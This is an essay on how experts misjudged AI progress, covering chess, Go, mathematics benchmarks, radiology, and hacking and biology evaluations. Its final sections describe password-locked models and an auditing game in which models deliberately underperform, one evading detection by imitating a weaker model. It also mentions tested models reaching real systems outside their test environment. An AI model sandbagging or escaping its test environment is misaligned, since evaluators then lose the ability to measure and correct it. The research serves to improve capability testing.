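Seymour Papert, the MIT researcher who had arranged the game, was not satisfied, and in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) he asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. The question is fair, because Dreyfus had used the weakness of existing programs as evidence that digital computers were close to their limit, which was a claim about the future. Still, he had been right to doubt Simon's deadline. Mac Hack could play respectable tournament chess, but no program in 1967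 was anywhere near the world championship.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Martin and Williams set out what Dreyfus would have had to rule out to be sure that chess was uncomputable in practice:

- A program might calculate every possible game. Claude Shannon, who wrote a pioneering paper on computer chess, estimated that there were at least $10^{120}$ of them, so this was hopeless.
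- There might be a mathematical shortcut. In the matchstick game nim, a short calculation gives the winning move without any look-ahead, but nobody knows of anything similar for chess.
- Programmers might write down experts' rules of thumb, so that the program examines only promising moves. Dreyfus thought this would fail because experts also know when to break the rules, and cannot put that knowledge into further rules.

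Martin and Williams think he overlooked a fourth possibility. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave extra credit to moves that had worked well in them. It could therefore use the experts' judgement without anybody having to put it into words.

This answer to Dreyfus is neat, but it probably overstates the importance of the stored games. Deep Blue also examined about 200 million positions a second, and the later program AlphaZero became very strong at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Papert's objection from 1968 is more fundamental. He complained that Dreyfus treated the question as yes or no and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Kasparov could not calculate chess completely, so a program did not have to do so to beat him.

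### A hundred years, ten years, two years

After Deep Blue's victory, people who wanted a game that computers could not win turned to Go. In July 1997 the *New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, as saying it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. *Notch one more for computers* repeats the passage.

In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014), the computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto gave good reasons to expect Go to be harder than chess. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves on a turn, and a game lasts about 350 moves. A chess program can also judge a position fairly well by adding up the value of the pieces and their locations, while the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it and on which groups will survive.

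From about 2005, programmers avoided the second problem with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays random moves from a position to the end of the game many times and counts how often each side wins. It then spends more time on the moves that look best. Programs improved quickly, and by 2014 the best were as strong as very good amateurs. Schaeffer now thought a computer might soon beat the top professionals, which ten years earlier he had not expected to see in his lifetime.

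In spring 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone handicap. Its programmer, Rémi Coulom, told *Wired* that a win without a handicap would take "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like to make predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reprints part of the *Wired* article, which says that almost all programmers expected computers to win eventually. Most of the doubters were Go players. In a comment underneath, a reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, but added that this would not produce the best results.

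The London company DeepMind used that combination. Its program AlphaGo had one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and both guided a Monte Carlo search. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016), AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, less than two years after Coulom had estimated that such a win would take ten.

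Feng-Hsiung Hsu, formerly Deep Blue's chief engineer, came closest. In 2007 he also gave Go about ten years, which was nearly right. But he was wrong about the method, because he expected the search methods used in chess to succeed and thought that Monte Carlo methods "won't play a significant role".

### Mathematics problems meant to last

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson 2024). The best models solved less than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist who had contributed some of the problems, expected them to remain hard for AI for at least several years. He thought that in the near term, anyone who solved them without being a specialist would need to be something like a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software.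 A commenter in the online chat of the Lean community (2024), whose members use software to check proofs, compared a very high score to beating the top humans at Go.

A month later OpenAI reported that its model o3 had scored about 25%. This was less impressive than it looked, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), though it had agreed not to train on them. When Epoch tested the released version of o3, the model scored about 10%. In September 2025 the best score was still just under 25%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), so Tao's forecast looked reasonable at that point.

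By then Epoch had added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48%) in May 2026. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves and the developers never saw them, so a leak is unlikely to explain the score. But the system had no limit on computation, so its score is not directly comparable with those from Epoch's usual tests.

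In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, solving the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. Because of the revision, the score can't be compared exactly with the 2025 score, but the revision can hardly explain most of the rise. The result came 22 months after Tao's forecast of "several years" and 14 months after Epoch said it might take "decades".

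FrontierMath mostly checks final answers, so a high score does not show that a model can write a good proof. But Tao and Epoch had made predictions about solving these problems, and the scores are enough to test those predictions.

### Forecasts with numbers

Famous predictions are a biased sample because people like to repeat the ones that turned out badly. Forecasts collected in advance, with a date and a way of scoring them, are a fairer sample.

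In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a forecasting competition on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The median forecast for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual result was 50.3%.

That result came from Minerva, a model Google released on the day of the deadline. If it had appeared a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better. But they had also expected models to take until about 2025 to get half the problems right. They were too optimistic about a test of recognising images altered to fool the model, where they expected a score of 70.4% and the best result was 66.6%.

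In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people who had done very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

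Events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, so a single surprise would not prove that the forecasters had been unreasonable. The MATH result is a second surprise, but it is not independent of the first, because both came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Someone who underestimated that improvement would have got both questions wrong.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

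Nine years later, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, about 1,200, and had trouble filling their vacancies. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His explanation is partly convincing. Programs had learned to detect many conditions in scans, some of them as well as specialists could. But each program usually handled only a few conditions, and its accuracy often fell in hospitals whose machines or patients differed from those in its training data. Advice to stop training radiologists also has to take into account their other work, such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and deciding which scans to do. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting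 images.

### Too early or too late

Simon, Gelernter and Hinton took success on part of a problem as a sign that the whole was nearly solved. Gelernter extrapolated from school geometry to number theory, and Hinton from reading scans to replacing radiologists. The rest of the problem was much harder or was a different kind of work.

The people who underestimated computers mostly made predictions about self-contained tasks that, unlike a radiologist's whole job, have a clear score. Developers can try many methods on such tasks and see at once which works best. A program can also practise by playing millions of games or attempting problems with known answers.

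Simon's prediction about chess failed even though chess has a clear score. The computers of 1957 were far too slow, and the necessary speed took decades to arrive. Forecasters in the 2010s and 2020s, by contrast, often underestimated progress. They assumed it would continue at roughly its recent pace, even though computing power and spending on AI were growing fast.

The pessimists were often right about the methods they knew. No program could calculate every game of chess, and the search methods that won at chess did not work well in Go. Tao said in an interview with Epoch AI that models were very bad at learning from a failed approach, and this criticism was probably fair too. But the limits of one method show that no computer can do a task only if there is no other method. Turing's proof about programs that stop covers every possible program, so it does not have this gap. Dreyfus tried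 to fill the gap with a theory of how people play chess, but as Papert pointed out, people's impressions of how their minds work do not tell them how a machine must work to get the same result.

The researchers who created MATH were more careful. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Steinhardt, reported that a small language model scored 5.4% and one 15 times larger scored 6.9%. If each tenfold increase in size kept adding the same number of percentage points, the number of further tenfold increases needed to reach 40% would be

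$$\frac{40-6.9}{(6.9-5.4)/\log_{10}15} \approx 26$$

The larger model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, so a model scoring 40% would need about $10^{35}$. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that better mathematical reasoning would probably require new algorithms, not just larger models.

Minerva passed 40% a year later with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and had it write out its reasoning. It scored 33.6% with a single attempt at each problem, and 50.3% when Google took the most common answer from many attempts. The calculation about size could still have been correct, because it applied only if nothing but size changed.

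## AI models judged unable to hack or to help make biological weapons

Companies and governments ask experts whether an AI model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A wrong answer can do much more harm than a wrong prediction about when a computer will win at Go. Early tests in both fields, published in the first months of 2024, found little danger. Other testers overturned the hacking result within two months by changing the test. The biology question is harder to settle because a good test takes months and needs a laboratory.

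### Meta's hacking test

Most large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an attacker make the program do things its programmers never intended. In April 2024 a team at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests that included exploiting such flaws. These tests used computer-generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted flaw, and the AI model being tested had to supply an input that exploited the flaw.

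No model did well. Most scored zero on the database problems, though GPT-4 scored 20%, and most scored zero on buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. The team concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt" attack and defence "in their present states".

This was a fairly careful denial. It covered only existing models, and the team noted that models better at coding also did better on these tests, so the ability might grow. Because the programs were new, no model could have memorised the answers, and the team had checked that each problem had a solution. But the test severely restricted how the model could respond. It received a whole program and had to reply with only the final answer, without writing out any reasoning, running the program or correcting a near miss.

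### The same models with tools

In June 2024 Glazunov and Brand (2024), who worked in Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, objected that no human expert works like that. They had built a scaffold called Naptime, named for the naps it might one day allow them to take. It changed the test in four ways:

- The model could reason in writing before it answered.
- It had tools for reading the code, doing exact calculations and watching the program run.
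- It could try something, see what happened and try again, for up to 16 steps.
- Software checked each solution automatically, and the model could start afresh up to 20 times, so one bad idea did not spoil the whole test.

Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt, with one attempt and with 20. These are the scores on the buffer overflow problems, where 1.00 is perfect:

| | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
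|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Google's headline figure was an improvement of up to 20 times, from the 0.05 that Meta had reported for GPT-4 Turbo to 1.00, but the first score came from a single attempt and the second was the best of several. With one attempt each, the improvement was about 35 times, and with 20 attempts each it was five times.

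Repeating Meta's test would not have revealed the ability. All the successes with the old prompt were partial and earned half a point, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off around 0.50 however many attempts the model had.

The tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that a scaffold cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. But some of the weaker models' failures occurred because Meta's prompt never mentioned that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

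A better test can also overstate a model's ability, as happened with their second set of problems, on other memory flaws. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime, but many of the generated programs had an unintended and much easier solution. With that shortcut removed, it scored 0.55, still above the 0.32 for 20 attempts with the old prompt.

Meta's low scores therefore understated what these models could do, even in April 2024. Its practical conclusion held up better. Glazunov and Brand described the models' new achievements as "admittedly rather basic", and thought that substantial progress was still needed before such tools would matter to a security researcher's daily work. Each test program is short and always contains a flaw, whereas a real attacker has to work out where to look in an enormous program. Meta's team had written that reliable success on its tests would indicate a significant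 breakthrough, but when Glazunov and Brand got GPT-4 Turbo to solve one type of test reliably, they did not think a breakthrough had happened.

### From single tasks to whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and half by 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of human experience.

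AISI repeatedly found that its own tests understated what models could do. Two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit on how much they could write rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones. A limit that barely affects an old model can thus hide much of what a new one can do, and a test that never changes becomes less sensitive as models improve. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

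To measure the trend, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. If the length doubles every $d$ months, it grows in a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI put $d$ at 8 months, which means growth of 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

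The exact rates are uncertain because experts guessed how long most tasks would take a person, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. But Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI knew was low. AISI no longer had tasks hard enough to find where the model would fail.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many connected steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

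Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. This caution was justified, because within weeks AISI received a newer version of the model that completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but even one completion of Cooling Tower was enough to show that the newer version could do what the earlier one had not.

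Mythos Preview succeeded in tests where it started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs mean the true success rate on this range is probably at least 78%.

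Again, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also ran the models without their cyber safeguards, so the result measures their ability rather than what the public could get them to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the progress seriously enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that models under test in 2026 also reached real systems outside the test environment.

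### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Some people suspected hype, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and reached a different conclusion for each skill. To measure how well models exploit flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which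 both models scored close to the maximum.

Models' ability to find flaws is harder to judge, because no public benchmark was difficult enough to separate the best models. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a leap in ability, but people were also searching much harder than before, because Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

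The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools, but those tools had left few flaws to find.

Part of the surge may therefore have come from an ability that older models already had but nobody had paid to use. A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and budget.

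### Biology on paper

A computer can check in seconds whether a hacking attempt has worked, but nobody can test a biological weapon that way. Researchers instead measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do at written plans or harmless laboratory work with an AI model than with only the internet.

In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, published the results of an exercise in which about a dozen small teams planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams could use a language model and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, the exercise could have detected only a very large difference.

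OpenAI published a bigger experiment the same month. It randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use the internet with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI used a stricter threshold to account for testing many outcomes. It described the uplift as at most mild and the result as inconclusive, which was fairer than claiming there was no effect.

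Later studies of written tasks found large effects. In AISI's trends report, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. These studies show that "AI gives little help with biology on paper" was no longer a safe summary, though they do not prove the 2024 results wrong, because they used different tasks.

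### Novices in a laboratory

A good written plan does not give someone the skill to carry it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps with the physical work. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the skills needed to make a virus. Seventy-seven could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, and 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

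Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed a core set of three tasks, which was the main outcome. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Other results favored the group with AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% versus 62.5%. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after learning that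 completion rates were low, so it is suggestive at best.

The participants had trouble getting good help from the models. Models often made errors in the design work for one task, and a novice may not notice a wrong answer. Two in five participants never showed the model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements.

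People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. AISI, however, reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison is strong evidence about whether more practice with the models helps, because the participants chose how much to use them.

### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

A statistically significant result would be unlikely if AI made no difference. A result that is not significant could mean that the AI model is useless, or that it is useful but the trial was too small to show it. The interval in this trial is more informative than the lack of significance, because it shows that the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

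The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Since only about 6% of participants finished the core tasks, the trial had a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose that somebody had thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to make no difference. If a trial of a useless model correctly gives a null result 95% of the time, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a doubling after the null result at

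$$\frac{(1-0.36)\times 0.5}{(1-0.36)\times 0.5 + 0.95\times 0.5} \approx 0.40$$

The trial should therefore have lowered this person's probability only from 50% to 40%. With 90% power, the same null result would have lowered it to about 10%, but the trial would have needed roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

The trial still shows that the models of mid-2025 did not make most novices competent, since 73 of the 77 people with AI did not finish the core tasks. Hong and colleagues judge that average effects above about 2.6 times are unlikely. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. It supplied an equipped laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so passing it would not show that a person could make a weapon.

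### Results that expire

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025. The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and developers had released stronger models by then. Better models could reduce some of the obstacles the paper describes, such as the design errors or the failure to notice what a novice needs to be told. Scaffolds built for biology and people's growing experience with AI could reduce others. Hong and colleagues write that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

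Later models will not necessarily provide much more help. A better model does not improve the user's manual skill, and a mistake in the laboratory may take days to show. Hacking is probably the easier skill for developers to improve because, like chess, it gives a program immediate results. But on Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100% between one OpenAI model and its successors, so a trial of last year's models is weak evidence that this year's cannot help.

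### Precaution without proof

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can complete a trial like this one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said it had not established that the model had reached the danger threshold in its safety policy, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for all earlier models. In Anthropic's own small trial, people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a written planning task as people with only the internet.

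OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to GPT-5.3-Codex's capability in hacking. Anthropic had firmer grounds for restricting Mythos Preview two months later, because that model had already demonstrated the ability to hack.

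A precautionary decision means only that the developer's tests are not good enough to rule out that a model can help make a weapon. Participants in Hong's trial who had access to models including Opus 4 did not do significantly better at the core tasks than the other participants. Anthropic may therefore have been more cautious than the danger required, but the trial could not rule out that access to the models doubled the odds of success.

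Keeping safeguards as a precaution can also block harmless questions from biologists. Its main advantage is that an insensitive test is not enough to remove the safeguards, because the developer keeps them until it can rule out the dangerous ability. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for a better test. If it instead argues that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, a test that misses those abilities makes the release look safer.

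## How much ability testers miss when the answer is known

To decide how far to trust a null result, testers need to know how much their methods miss. Researchers who scanned unresponsive patients estimated this by also scanning patients who visibly followed commands. AI researchers have better options, because they can retest the same model with stronger methods, or build a model with a hidden skill and see whether testers find it.

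### Gains measured in training compute

A rise of ten percentage points may be trivial on one test and a large advance on another. To compare improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much extra computing power, or compute, a developer would have to spend on training to get the same rise. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it as follows:

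1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute $C$.
2. Improve the model without repeating its original training, for example by giving it a tool, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate $C'$, the compute needed to train an *unimproved* model that reaches the new score.
4. Divide the second amount by the first:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the improvement was therefore equivalent to using more than 20 times as much training compute, although the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Testers who ran the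 model without its tools would have missed this improvement.

The figure of 20 is rough. The definition assumes that developers train every model as efficiently as possible, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on little text for its size, so a better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less compute. Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other people's papers and are not very confident in any single estimate.

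Most of the improvements they examined had a gain above 5. Step-by-step prompting had a gain above 9 on many tests, and the extra training and voting used for Minerva's mathematics results had a gain above 2,000 on two benchmarks. But each gain applies only to the test it was measured on. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on tests of following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests.

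### Better testing compared with a better model

In March 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the gains from better elicitation with those from a newer model. Its 195 tasks included building a simple web server, fixing a broken one and answering hard science questions. With a basic scaffold, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions completed 5% of them, and the version released in June 2023 completed 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced about as large an improvement.

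METR then tried to raise the score itself. It added tools, improved the prompts and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on human ratings, chose the best one. The score rose to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to get much better performance from a model that a competent developer has already fine-tuned to act as an agent.

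This result was somewhat reassuring for testers, but METR had spent only a day or two on the raw model, so it may have overstated OpenAI's contribution. METR also lacked full access to GPT-4 and could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service, so someone with a stolen copy might have achieved more than 38%.

Other testers have found much larger gains on a model that had already been trained. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a set of hacking exercises on which earlier work with GPT-4o had reported a success rate of up to 40%. After five weeks of work on prompts and scaffolds, Petrov, Volkov and two colleagues reached 92% with the same model. Google's Naptime had already shown a similar gain on Meta's hacking test.

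More recent results are just as mixed. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over a minimal one. The difference later shrank, perhaps only because the benchmark had become too easy. METR (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, did not let models complete longer tasks than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds did. When METR resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code about 51% of the time, and GPT-5 did better with Codex 14.5% of the time. Quadrupling the amount of text that Claude Code could use barely changed the result.

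*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 14 points if runs that crashed because of a software fault counted as failures, and 28 if they were left out. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

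Part of the difference probably came from the tools, because the simplest scaffold browsed the web differently from the other two. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to save money, and the gaps might be smaller with it on.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that runs 18 models with several scaffolds. After controlling for cost and benchmark, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. On one set of questions, the same change of scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others'. A tester who reuses a scaffold tuned on last year's model may therefore underestimate this year's.

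Testers have no standard correction to apply to a score. Gains seem to be largest when the first test lacked something basic, such as tools or room to reason, and smaller when the first test was already competent. But each of these studies compares one method with another, and none measures how much ability both methods missed.

### Models with a locked skill

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding the skill themselves. They trained models to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a weaker model. With the password, they could measure what each model could do. They then tried to recover that performance without the password, as an outside tester would have to.

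The researchers locked models' ability to write code, solve competition mathematics problems, explain mistakes in code, and answer multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

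The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the recovered score often stayed well below the true one, however many there were. This is a problem for testing a skill at which the tested model is better than anyone who could write the examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This needs someone who can recognise a good answer, but not someone who can write one. It recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to learn from.

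Earlier password locks were not specially designed to withstand clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues tested prompting on ordinary password-locked models and on models with a more robust lock. Prompting recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions from both kinds. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the more robust lock.

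### An exercise in catching sandbaggers

In all these experiments, the researchers knew there was something to find. Real testers don't know this, and may waste time on a model that is already doing its best or wrongly accuse it of sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) therefore included honest models in an exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with other researchers.

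One team prepared five models. Cedar sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on many tests and Oak only on hacking tasks, while Baobab, Maple and Yew were honest. To make false alarms more likely, the team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team, which did not know which models were sandbagging, had to estimate how likely each one was to be doing so. It had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

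| Model | Truth | Testers' probability of sandbagging, without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the testers were right about only one of the five models, Oak. They accused all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase they caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but wrongly changed their minds about Oak. They were therefore right about two models out of five, compared with an average of two and a half from tossing a coin.

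The rules may have inflated the stated probabilities, because the testers could win only by giving every sandbagger a probability of at least 90%. Taylor and colleagues also note that a handful of models and one team of testers are too few to give reliable error rates. In an easier practice round, a similar analysis detected one of two sandbaggers and produced no false alarms.

Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Yew was a copy of a weaker model that the testers already had for comparison, padded to look larger. The testers therefore expected more of it and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Changing the prompts did not separate honest models from those hiding their ability either, because honest models sometimes improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts unrelated to the task.

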